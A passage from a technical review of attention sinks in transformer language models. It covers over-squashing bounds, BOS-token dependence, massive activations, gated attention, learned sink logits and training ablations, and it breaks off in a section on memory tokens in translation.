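Over-squashing is a loss of sensitivity to particular input tokens. The causal mask makes this loss greater for later tokens, because information from an early token can reach the last position by more routes. With five tokens and three layers, there are 15 routes from the first token to the last position but only one from the last token to that position. Barbero, Banino and colleagues use this to explain why Gemini 1.5 was better at reporting the first digit of a long string than the last. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits.

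### How a sink weakens the paths between tokens

Over-squashing theory provides the bound that Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues use. It limits how much a small change in the initial vector of token $i$ can alter the vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers. For one head, and leaving out normalization constants,

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C\sum_{i=k_0\le k_1\le\dots\le k_L=j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar A^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}},\qquad \bar A^{(\ell)}_{ab}=A^{(\ell)}_{ab}+\delta_{ab}.$$

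Each term of the sum corresponds to one path, which in every layer either stays at its position or moves to a later token that attends to it. The term's size is the product of the attention weights along the path. $\delta_{ab}$, which is 1 when $a=b$ and 0 otherwise, represents the residual connection, and $C$ depends on the other weights of the network. The 2025 version extends the bound to several heads by adding up their attention weights.

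A small example has three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a head that passes on their vectors unchanged. Without a sink, each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. With a sink, each token gives 90% of its attention to a BOS token whose value vector is zero, and spreads the remaining 10% as before. The table shows how strongly a change in $a$ affects $c$ after two layers.

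| Path | Without a sink | With a sink |
|---|---|---|
| $a\to a\to c$ | 2 × 0.333 = 0.667 | 1.1 × 0.033 = 0.037 |
| $a\to b\to c$ | 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.167 | 0.05 × 0.033 = 0.002 |
| $a\to c\to c$ | 0.333 × 1.333 = 0.444 | 0.033 × 1.033 = 0.034 |
| Total | 1.278 | 0.073 |

The sink makes each move between tokens ten times weaker, so the path through $b$, which takes two moves, becomes 100 times weaker. After three layers without a sink, $c$ depends more on $a$ (3.62) than on its own starting vector (2.37). With the sink, $c$ depends much less on $a$ (0.12) than on its own starting vector (1.10), so it mostly keeps its own content.

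In this example the sum is the exact effect, because the attention weights are constants and all the paths change the output in the same direction. In a real network, the contributions of different paths can cancel, and the true effect may be far below the bound, so reducing the bound doesn't guarantee a smaller effect. The 2024 derivation also treats attention weights as independent of the input, which, as *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out, neglects the queries and keys. Changing a word changes its key too, so later tokens may attend to it more or less than before.

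A sink also weakens useful paths. The same small sum that protects $c$ from irrelevant changes in $a$ would be a case of over-squashing if $c$ needed information from $a$. The theory therefore works only if heads use their sinks selectively.

### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measured the effect directly in Gemma 7B. They changed one word of a prompt and tracked how far the vectors of the other tokens moved in each layer. With BOS in front of the prompt, the disturbance spread less. This measurement is better evidence than the bound because it includes the effects of cancellation and changes in attention.

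But Gemma's developers trained it with BOS, so its vectors might become unstable without it simply because the input is unfamiliar. Gemma 2, a later model, scored badly on a public leaderboard, and in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, the maintainers said the most likely cause was test prompts that lacked BOS. Over-mixing would lower the scores, but so would any other disruption caused by leaving out BOS.

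The second test compares the three sizes of Llama 3.1. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues counted a head as having a sink only if BOS received more than 80% of its attention on average, a stricter threshold than the usual 30%. The share of such heads was about 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. These models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, so sinks are more common in the deeper models, as the theory predicts. But the larger models also have wider vectors and up to 16 times as many heads. If more of their heads are idle on any given text, the no-op account predicts the same trend.

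### Tests that vary the training

To test the effect of text length, the team trained small language models of about 120 million parameters on contexts of 128 to 2,048 tokens, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on the shortest contexts had almost no sinks, and the sink rate rose with context length. This result is the theory's most distinctive success, although Sun, Canziani and colleagues later found that sinks depend on short contexts in training.

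Longer contexts also give a head that is looking for one particular token more irrelevant tokens to ignore. A no-op account could therefore explain the trend without any build-up over layers. Gu and colleagues found the opposite relationship when only the test text gets longer. A trained model's sink rate tends to fall on longer texts, probably because more tokens compete with the sink for attention. The theory fits this result only if it is a claim about what training favours, since a trained model doesn't strengthen its sinks when it has more tokens to mix.

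Another set of training runs varied how the developers packed documents into a context and where they put BOS. Some runs let tokens attend to earlier documents in the same context, and others used a mask to confine attention to the current document. The figures are rounded, and lower loss means better prediction.

| Attention in training | BOS in training | Input at test time | Sink rate (%) | Loss |
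|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across documents | None | Text | 65 | 2.7 |
| Across documents | Always first in the context | BOS and text | 91 | 2.7 |
| Across documents | Always first in the context | Text | 0 | Over 7 |
| Within documents | None | Text | 28 | 2.7 |
| Within documents | Before each document | BOS and text | 83 | 2.7 |
| Within documents | Before each document | Text | 50 | 2.7 |
| Within documents | Always first in the context | BOS and text | 91 | 2.7 |
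| Within documents | Always first in the context | Text | 0 | Over 7 |

When BOS always comes first in training, the model ties its sink to that token, and removing BOS destroys the sink and the model's predictions. A model trained without BOS predicts just as well as one trained with BOS, and forms a sink at whatever token comes first. The damage from removing BOS therefore doesn't show that language modelling needs it. Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training matched models with and without BOS. In their longer runs, accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, was 47.8% with BOS and 47.9% without, and results on the other tests differed little.

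The runs with attention confined to documents are harder for the theory to explain. Without BOS, only 28% of heads had a sink, which fits the theory because short documents leave less to mix. But placing BOS before each document raised the rate to 83% without improving the loss. The amount of text available for mixing was essentially the same, so the number of sinks seems to depend partly on whether the model has a convenient token to use as one. However, these models are small and shallow compared with Llama, and a need for sinks that grows with depth might not affect their loss.

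### Massive activations and compressed middle layers

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, by Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), connects the theory to another observation. In the middle layers of language models, the token vectors of a text seem to occupy very few directions. To measure this, they take the matrix $X$ of token vectors and its singular values $\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the part of the total squared length that lies along the $j$-th main direction. From these they compute an entropy:

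$$H(X)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

Entropy is high when the vectors spread over many directions and close to zero when one direction dominates. It drops in the middle layers and rises towards the end, forming a "compression valley". In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the valley began where BOS developed massive activations and attention sinks appeared. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the BOS vector correlated with changes in entropy at −0.9 and with changes in the sink rate one layer later at 0.58. In the Pythia models, all three patterns emerged together after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

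They prove that one very long vector is enough to create the valley. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS vector, $R$ the total squared length of all the others, and $\alpha$ the fraction of $R$ that lies along the BOS direction. The largest singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R,$$

because $\sigma_1^2$ is the most squared length that any single direction can capture, and the BOS direction already captures $M+\alpha R$. If $M$ is much larger than $R$, nearly all the weight falls on one direction and the entropy must be close to zero.

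An experiment on Llama-3-8B supports the causal claim. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward network adds to BOS, so that its vector never became massive. Entropy in the middle layers then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate dropped from at least 85% to zero. In some models, however, the sinks remained after the compression disappeared.

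From these results they propose that language models work in three phases. The first fifth of the layers mixes information broadly. From there until about 85% of the way through, massive activations compress the representation and sinks halt most of the mixing. In the last layers, the lengths of the vectors even out, and many heads attend to the current or previous token instead of a sink. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start out long, and the network reaches a similar state by shortening all of them except the BOS vector.

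The term "compression" can be misleading here because the entropy includes BOS itself. For example, 99 token vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, have an entropy of 6.6 bits. Adding a BOS vector of length 1,000 at right angles to the rest reduces the entropy to 0.002 bits, but the original 99 vectors are as distinct as before. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that ordinary tokens lose information or become more alike. For the same reason, the rise in entropy after the Llama experiment doesn't show whether removing the sinks made ordinary tokens more or less similar, which is the comparison needed to test the over-mixing theory.

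Other results suggest that ordinary information survives compression. Linear probes classify text best from vectors 25% to 75% of the way through the network, while next-word prediction keeps improving to the end. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues take this as evidence that compression helps classification, but the probes might also do well in spite of compression. Evo, a DNA model, also develops massive activations and sinks. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends taking Evo's vectors from layer 10, just before compression sets in at layer 11.

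### When a sink makes tokens more alike

Concentrating attention on one token can also increase mixing. In the attention-only networks that Wu and colleagues analyse, collapse happens because all the other tokens attend, directly or indirectly, to one token. If every token gave 90% of its attention to the first one, the largest distance between tokens would shrink at least tenfold in each layer. A sink protects the differences between tokens only if the residual connection preserves each token's existing vector and the sink adds little to it.

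If the sink has a large value vector, whether it makes tokens more similar depends on how similarity is measured. Fesser and colleagues show that adding the same vector to every token preserves the differences between them. For example, adding $(3,3)$ to the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$, which are as far apart as before, but their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.96. The next normalization step rescales both to their original length, which shrinks the distance between them by a factor of five. A shared vector can therefore shrink the differences between tokens without erasing them. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also finds that heavily attended tokens can push the others towards a few shared directions, and that gates weaken this effect.

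Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, tested whether denser attention makes tokens more alike in trained models. For each head, they compared two extremes: every token attending only to itself, and every token attending evenly to all visible tokens. Their analysis includes the residual connection, normalization and the head's combined value and output matrix. In principle, that matrix can cancel the averaging, so that denser attention makes tokens less alike. In the four models they studied, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma 7B, few heads met the condition for denser attention to reduce similarity. Roughly half met the condition under which it must increase similarity, and the rest met neither. When they replaced the real attention weights with even ones, the average cosine similarity between tokens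 rose significantly.

This is the best support for the mechanism, because it doesn't involve removing BOS from the input. But it covers one attention step at a time with everything else held fixed, so it doesn't show how much similarity would build up over a whole network, or whether a network trained without sinks would learn matrices that compensate.

The same work also notes that a token attending only to itself avoids mixing too, so over-mixing alone can't explain why models usually learn sinks instead. "Diagonal" heads, counted as those that put at least 40% of their attention on the current token, make up 9.5% of the heads in Gemma 7B, 6% in GPT-2 medium and 0.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that sinks are usually easier to learn because they need smaller weights. In a simplified case with 1,024 token vectors at right angles to one another, directing all attention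 to one token requires a weight size of 32, the square root of 1,024, while making every token attend to itself requires 1,024. Diagonal attention also adds an update based on the token's own vector, so a sink works better when the head should contribute nothing. This brings the explanation back to the no-op.

### How the theory differs from the no-op account

In an individual head, such as Gemma's apostrophe head, the two accounts describe the same event, and both predict that the sink's value vector shouldn't matter. Fu and colleagues confirmed this in two models with standard attention. When they set the first token's value vector to zero in every head, performance barely dropped.

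The no-op and over-mixing theories differ about what creates the need for a sink. If sinks are no-ops, their number should depend on how often heads have nothing useful to add, even in a shallow network. Sinks form in models with a single attention layer, such as the one trained on Bigram-Backcopy, where mixing can't build up across layers. In deeper models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sink strength in the middle and late layers varies between prompts, as expected if heads respond to the text. Sinks may therefore arise because individual heads sometimes need to add nothing, and preventing over-mixing may be a useful side effect. The fact that a sink stabilizes a trained network is not evidence that it formed for that reason.

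The over-mixing theory also predicts that the need for sinks grows with depth and context length, even if each head's task stays the same. Testing this would require models that differ only in depth or context length, and a measure of how similar ordinary tokens become when the sinks are suppressed. The theory implies that moving enough attention from the sink back to ordinary tokens should do harm. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with a BOS token that summarizes the prompt, the attention that BOS lost moved to the prompt's own tokens, yet performance improved. The models can therefore tolerate more attention to ordinary tokens than they normally give them, at least when BOS carries useful information.

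## Training language models with and without the causes of sinks

Researchers have tested what causes sinks by training language models from scratch and changing one part of the design, data or training loss at a time. Gu and colleagues ran the widest range of these tests, mostly on models with about 60 million parameters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues later ran many more on models with 7 billion parameters.

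### Giving heads a dedicated sink

Xiao and colleagues trained three 160-million-parameter models with the same recipe. The first was standard. The second used off-by-one softmax, which is equivalent to adding a token with an all-zero key and value. The third had a learned token at the start of every training text. They measured each model's perplexity on a long book, using a cache that kept a few initial tokens and the most recent ones.

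| Initial tokens kept | Standard | Off-by-one softmax | Learned sink token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.87 | 29,214 | 1,235 |
| 1 | 18.49 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| 2 | 18.05 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| 4 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The third model needs only its learned token, while the off-by-one model still relies on other initial tokens. But the learned token makes the model more fragile. Losing it raises perplexity to 1,235, while removing all initial tokens from the standard model raises it only to 27.87. The learned token is useful for streaming but doesn't noticeably improve the model on ordinary text, where it and the standard model had similar training loss and similar scores on seven benchmarks.

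Sun, Chen and colleagues instead gave each head an explicit bias, made up of a learned key and a learned value that belong to no token in the text. Massive activations do not form with these biases, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes. Gu and colleagues tested the key and the value separately. In the table, "added target" means the learned token or key.

| Addition | Sink rate at added target (%) | Sink rate at first text token (%) | Loss | Massive activations |
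|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2 | 3.73 | Yes |
| Learned token | 74.1 | 0.0 | 3.72 | Yes, in the learned token |
| Learned key and value | 72.8 | 0.0 | 3.72 | No |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3 | 0.0 | 3.72 | No |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5 | 3.73 | Yes |

Adding a learned key with no value replaces the first-token sink completely, but adding only a value has almost no effect. Learning a value along with the key doesn't lower the loss. This favours the view that sinks let a head do nothing (a no-op) over the view that they add a fixed bias, at least in models this small.

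In a further test, the added value was fixed at a nonzero vector, so any head attending to the added key also received an unwanted constant. With a vector of length 5, the sink rate at the added key fell to 44%. With length 20, it fell to 1.5%, and 26% of heads used the first token as a sink again. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.73. Heads therefore move to another target when attending to a sink would add an unwanted vector to their output.

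The table also shows that the number of sinks is a poor measure of how much a model depends on them. Adding a key raises the share of heads with a sink from 18% to 73%, but the loss hardly changes. Most of those heads evidently worked without a strong sink when they had no convenient target.

### Optimization, data and the position of the sink

Sinks are absent at the start of training. In Gu and colleagues' standard setup, with 5 billion training tokens and 20,000 steps, they appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened them, even when training ran longer. Batch size had no effect. When the team trained for the same number of steps on a much smaller dataset, the sinks disappeared, and a further check indicated that overfitting was not the cause.

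The training data can also move the sink. Replacing the first token of every training text with a random one raised the first-token sink rate from 18% to 27%. Replacing the first two moved most of the sink to the second token, where the rate was 14%, compared with 2% at the first. When the same token always appeared in second or third place, the sink moved to that token. Sinks form easily at the first position because attention mixes nothing from other tokens into it, but training can favour another position.

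The loss function also affects where the sink forms. In prefix language modelling, the model doesn't have to predict the first few tokens of a text, and the sink can form at any of them. Weight decay, which continually shrinks a model's weights during training, can make first-token sinks more or less common. Without it, 15% of heads had a first-token sink. A coefficient of 0.5 raised this to 41% but worsened the loss from 3.72 to 3.80, while a coefficient of 2 cut the rate to 6% and worsened the loss to 4.23.

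Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that the sink rate indicates how well training is going. In their 7-billion-parameter models, doubling the training data from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens raised the sink rate from 46% to 63% and lowered perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5. A learning rate that was too low gave a sink rate of 19% and a perplexity of 11.8. But as the weight-decay results also show, a model can have more sinks and predict worse. Keeping the learning rate at its peak instead of lowering it over time raised the sink rate to 57% while perplexity worsened to 10.7.

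### Removing the sum-to-one constraint

The best test of the softmax explanation changes only the normalization. Gu and colleagues trained one model with plain sigmoid attention and another that divided the sigmoid weights by their sum. The first had a sink rate of 0.4% and a loss of 3.70, while the second had a sink rate of 30% and a loss of 3.74. To make the sink rates comparable, they rescaled the first model's weights to sum to one when measuring sinks. Forcing positive weights to sum to one is therefore enough to produce sinks, so the exponential function in softmax is not the cause.

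In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax attention with sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45% to 2.5% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. The sigmoid models had no massive activations at either size. Language models of this size don't need sinks if their attention weights can be small.

### Ablations at 7 billion parameters

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 32-layer Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each. They counted a head as having a sink if any position in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the attention on average, so their measure can detect a sink that moves a short distance.

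| Model | Perplexity | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (32 heads of dimension 128) | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| **Attention heads** | | | |
| 32 heads of dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9 | 829 |
| 32 heads of dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1 | 291 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 1,205 |
| **Feed-forward network** | | | |
| Older design without multiplication (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3 | 3,369 |
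| Replaced by more attention layers | 10.8 | 73.9 | 637 |
| **Normalization** | | | |
| Extra step after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Extra step, with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| Replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| **Gate on attention output** | | | |
| One per coordinate, set by the token's current vector | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
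| One per head, set by the token's current vector | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |
| One for all heads, set by the token's current vector | 10.2 | 31.2 | 316 |
| One per coordinate, set by the token's initial embedding | 10.0 | 31.1 | 1,966 |
| One per coordinate, fixed after training | 10.1 | 42.2 | 1,922 |

Head dimension has a large effect on the sink rate, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain geometrically. To attract most of the attention, the sink's key must be clearly separate from the keys of ordinary tokens, and eight coordinates leave little room for this. Shrinking 32 heads also reduces the model's total attention capacity. The model with 512 heads controls for this, because it has as many attention coordinates as the standard model, and its sink rate is still only 11%. Its predictions are worse, though, so small heads may also prevent useful computations that require sinks.

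Sinks and large activations also form in models without a feed-forward network that multiplies two functions of its input, although such a network produces the massive activations in trained Llama models. With a GELU feed-forward network, the activations still grow mostly in a single step, while in the model with only attention layers they build up gradually over many layers.

Models can form attention sinks without massive activations. When an additional normalization step limits how much each block can add to the residual stream, the largest activation falls to as little as 92, but 42% of heads keep their sinks. In the standard design, normalizing a vector with massive activations is a convenient way to obtain a nearly constant key.

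The gating results fit the no-op account well, since gates replace sinks best when they can shut off each head for individual tokens. A fixed gate can only scale a head's output by the same factor for every token, which smaller output weights could also do, and the sink rate stays at 42%. A gate computed from the token's current vector can shut off a head for one token and leave it on for the next, and with this gate sinks nearly disappear at equal perplexity. A single gate shared by all heads is less effective, presumably because different heads have to be idle at different tokens.

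### Why massive activations grow

If heads don't need massive activations to form sinks, the activations may grow for another reason. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, recent work traces them to the gradients that flow back into a sink during training. If 2,000 later tokens each give half of their attention to the first token, gradients from all of them flow back through its value vector and can add up to far more than an ordinary token receives.

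A long vector protects the token from these gradients. Before each block, normalization divides a vector $x$ by its root-mean-square size, $\mathrm{rms}(x)$, so a change of given size in $x$ has less effect when $x$ is long. The gradient $g_x$ that reaches the token is therefore limited by the gradient $g_y$ at the output of the normalization step:

$$\|g_x\|\le \frac{c\,\|g_y\|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)},$$

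where $c$ depends on the learned scaling factors. In tests on a trained model, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that removing any one large coordinate left the product of $\|g_x\|$ and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ roughly constant. The protection therefore comes from the length of the whole vector, and no single coordinate is special. Training the same design again with a different random seed also put the massive activations in different coordinates.

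Weight decay limits this growth. In a 51-million-parameter model, activations in general kept growing when researchers removed weight decay partway through training and shrank when they left it on. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient, so a quarter of the decay would about double the peak. At 7 billion parameters, Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found a larger peak without weight decay. The largest activation was 12,275, about three times that of the standard model, while the sink rate fell from 46% to 34%.

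The gradient account would also explain why a learned sink token develops massive activations and a learned key does not. The token's vector passes through every layer and collects gradients from each, whereas the key is a separate parameter in each head. But a learned key also gives the head a constant target directly, so the model doesn't need a massive activation to create one. Gu and colleagues' runs are consistent with either explanation.

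### Gated attention in larger models

Bondarenko and colleagues introduced gates to remove outliers from BERT and small language models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested them at a much larger scale. Their main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The most effective gate multiplies each head's output $o_i$, coordinate by coordinate, by numbers between 0 and 1:

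$$o_i' = o_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_g).$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalized vector of the token that is attending, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

| Gate | Attention to first token (%) | Largest activation (average over layers) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One per coordinate | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
| One per head | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 |
| One per coordinate, shared by all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
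| On the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Fixed after training | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 |
| One per coordinate, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row has the same inputs and nearly the same form as the best one, but it can never reduce an output by more than half. With this gate, the first token keeps almost all its attention. Sinks disappear only when the gate can reduce a head's output to nearly zero.

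A gate on the value vectors fails to remove sinks for a related reason. It depends on the token being attended to, so it can't switch off a head for one attending token and leave it on for another. The gate still reduces the largest activation by 88%, which again shows that sinks don't require massive activations.

### Why gated models predict better

Perplexity falls when sinks disappear, but the gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 achieves almost half of the improvement with the sink intact, so the fall alone doesn't show that sinks were harming the model. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity. In standard attention, only a weighted average separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so together they amount to a single linear map of limited rank. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions.

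Normalizing each head's output separately also introduces a nonlinearity, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847 without any gate, about two thirds of the full improvement. Because normalization gives every head's output roughly the same length, a head can no longer shrink its output by attending to a short value vector, although the output matrix could still map that vector's direction to nearly zero. The gain suggests that most of the benefit of gating doesn't depend on making it easier for heads to contribute almost nothing.

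The gate's extra parameters do not explain the improvement. Adding 16 heads adds as many parameters as the best gate but only lowered perplexity to 5.953. In a comparison of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, Qiu and colleagues narrowed the gated model's feed-forward networks to match the size of the ungated one. With the gate, perplexity was 6.13 and accuracy on school mathematics problems was 70.2%, compared with 6.18 and 69.1% without it.

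Gated models also trained more stably. At a high learning rate, the standard version of a 48-layer model diverged, while the gated version reached its best perplexity. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic.

The two designs perform about equally on long inputs within their training length. With 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, and the standard model scored 79.5. When Qiu and colleagues stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard one 31.7. They suspect that sinks depend on a particular position encoding and adapt badly when it changes, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

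*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* connects gates to the gradient account of massive activations. With a gate, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$ with respect to the sink's value vector is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}A_{ts}\,(g_t\odot\delta_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the gate at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the gated output. When a head is idle at token $t$, its gate is nearly closed, so token $t$ sends almost no gradient back to the sink. In a 410-million-parameter model, the first token's value gradient was 25 times the average of other tokens without a gate and 5.7 times with one. The largest activation fell from 320 to 67.

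Forcing the gate open in a trained model, without changing any weights, increased the first token's value gradient. The gate therefore reduces the gradient directly, in addition to any effect it had on the weights during training. This helps explain why gates suppress massive activations, but it doesn't establish whether the smaller gradients also help prevent the sink.

The effect of gating may depend on scale. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained eight-layer models with about a million parameters. Adding a gate did not reproduce the published reduction in sinks, but changing only the training objective removed nearly all of the sink. Models this small are weak evidence about large ones, but they show that a gate doesn't guarantee that sinks disappear.

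### Learned sink logits in practice

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned sink logit, which is a simpler change than a gate because it adds only one trained number per head. The gpt-oss model card doesn't compare these models with otherwise identical ones that lack the sink logit.

In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) added sink logits to a 16-layer test model with about 10 billion parameters while designing a model for the Chinese company MiniMax. In some heads the logit absorbed much of the attention, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The logits did not clearly or consistently improve perplexity on a set of tasks for AI agents, and the team left them out of the final design.

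This result differs from that of Gu and colleagues, whose learned keys replaced the first-token sink entirely. A likely reason is that a sink logit's score, unlike a learned key's, can't vary with the query, which makes it harder for a head to be idle at one token and active at the next. Off-by-one softmax also uses a fixed score, and Xiao and colleagues found that it too only partly replaced the initial tokens. The sink logit's lack of a value vector can't explain the difference, because a learned key with a value of zero worked just as well.

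The two experiments also differ in other ways, including model size and the use of sparse attention. In MiniMax's design, each group of heads selects at most 16 blocks of 128 tokens to read. Lai and colleagues at first forced the model to include the opening block, but found that it learned to select that block anyway, so the model keeps its first-token sink even when it can choose which blocks to read.

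### Which released models use these designs

Both designs are now in use, but neither is universal. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, also has gates in its 24 full-attention layers, according to Rizwan and colleagues. Its other 69 layers use linear attention, which carries forward a fixed-size summary and has no softmax. The gpt-oss models and MiMo-V2-Flash use learned sink logits. MiniMax-M3 uses the sparse attention that Lai and colleagues designed, which has no sink logit in its final recipe.

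Developers can therefore build large, capable models with or without a replacement for the sink. None of these releases isolates the effect of that choice, because the models also differ in data, size and many other features.

### Do longer contexts produce more sinks or fewer?

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that small models trained on longer contexts had more sinks, as the over-mixing theory predicts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that models trained only on long contexts had very few sinks. They controlled context length by choosing which positions in a text counted towards the training loss. For example, a model with loss only from position 1,024 onwards was never trained to predict a token from a short context.

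| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1 | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3 | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 30,634 |

The sink rate hardly depends on the longest context but collapses when short contexts no longer count in training. Fewer training targets can't explain the collapse, because the runs that end at 5,120 and 6,144 have about as many targets per text as the standard run. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads make short-range predictions. By attending to the first token, a head can ignore distant text when only the nearby words matter.

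However, the sink rates all come from texts of 64 tokens. In the models trained only on long contexts, the training loss never applied at these early positions. Training still affects them, because later tokens attend to them, but attention from early tokens may look quite different from attention at positions where the loss applied. The low sink rates therefore don't establish that heads lack sinks at position 3,000.

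The sink may also have moved out of the measured range. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with prefix language modelling, the sink could appear at any token the model didn't have to predict. A model with no loss on its first 1,023 positions has many such tokens, and a 64-token test would miss a sink at position 500. The parallel is loose, because the prefix experiment also changed the attention mask. In three of the four long-context runs, the largest activations are eight to eleven times larger than in the standard model, so some token still seems to have an unusual role.

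If the sinks do disappear, both results can hold, because the experiments changed different things. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues lengthened the longest context and kept all the short ones, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed the short ones. A head that always has at least 1,000 tokens to attend to can produce an output near zero by spreading its attention evenly, if the value vectors are unrelated and largely cancel. With only ten such vectors of equal length, the average is still about 32% as long as each of them. A sink may therefore be more useful in a model that must handle both short and long contexts with the same heads than in one that handles only long contexts.

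This reconciliation would be a problem for the over-mixing theory, because it implies that heads spread their attention over many tokens, which sinks are supposed to prevent. The model trained with loss on positions 1,024 to 4,096 has the same perplexity as the standard one. If its heads have few sinks at late positions, a 32-layer model can process long texts well without using sinks to limit mixing.

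Part of the disagreement would remain even then. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues saw the sink rate rise between contexts of 128 and 2,048 tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter models show almost no change between 256 and 4,096, perhaps because larger models plateau at shorter contexts. Gu and colleagues also found that sinks do not form when each token can attend only to a small window of recent tokens. This seems to support the over-mixing theory, but a small window also prevents most tokens from attending to the first one, which makes it a poor target for attention.

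Researchers could first test the existing models without any new training. They could run them on 4,096-token texts, count only the attention from positions after 1,024, and look for sinks anywhere in the text. If the sink rates are similar, the conflict comes from how sinks were measured.

If they still differ, the next step would be to train models while independently varying the shortest context, the longest context and the number of layers, keeping the number of training targets the same. The over-mixing theory predicts that sinks at late positions become more common with longer contexts and more layers, even when no training targets have short contexts. If sinks mainly serve short-range prediction, their number should depend mostly on whether any training targets have short contexts, and much less on the number of layers.

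## Training with added memory and register tokens under full attention

Instead of a gate or a learned logit, designers can add whole tokens to a model. If every token can already attend to every other, the added tokens don't connect any tokens that were previously separate. They might still store information about the whole input, or give heads a harmless target for attention. They also add computation, because each one passes through the same layers as a word or a patch, and few experiments control for this.

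### Memory tokens in translation

Burtsev and colleagues tested memory tokens mainly on German-to-English translation. An encoder reads the memory tokens followed by the German sentence, and a decoder writes the English translation. The decoder can attend to the encoder's final vectors for the words and the memory tokens. In one variant, dedicated layers update the memory tokens. In another, German words can attend only to memory tokens, so information can pass between words only through the memory tokens. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over three training runs.

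| Encoder | Four-layer model | Six-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| No memory tokens | 19.01 | 24.65 |
| 5 memory tokens | 19.17 | – |
| 10 memory tokens | 19.15 | 25.07 |
| 20 memory tokens | 19.14 | 25.58 |
| 20, with separate update layers | – | 24.13 |
| 20, with one shared update layer | – | 25.73 |
| 10, words attend only to memory | 11.20 | – |
| 20, words attend only to memory | 10.41 | – |

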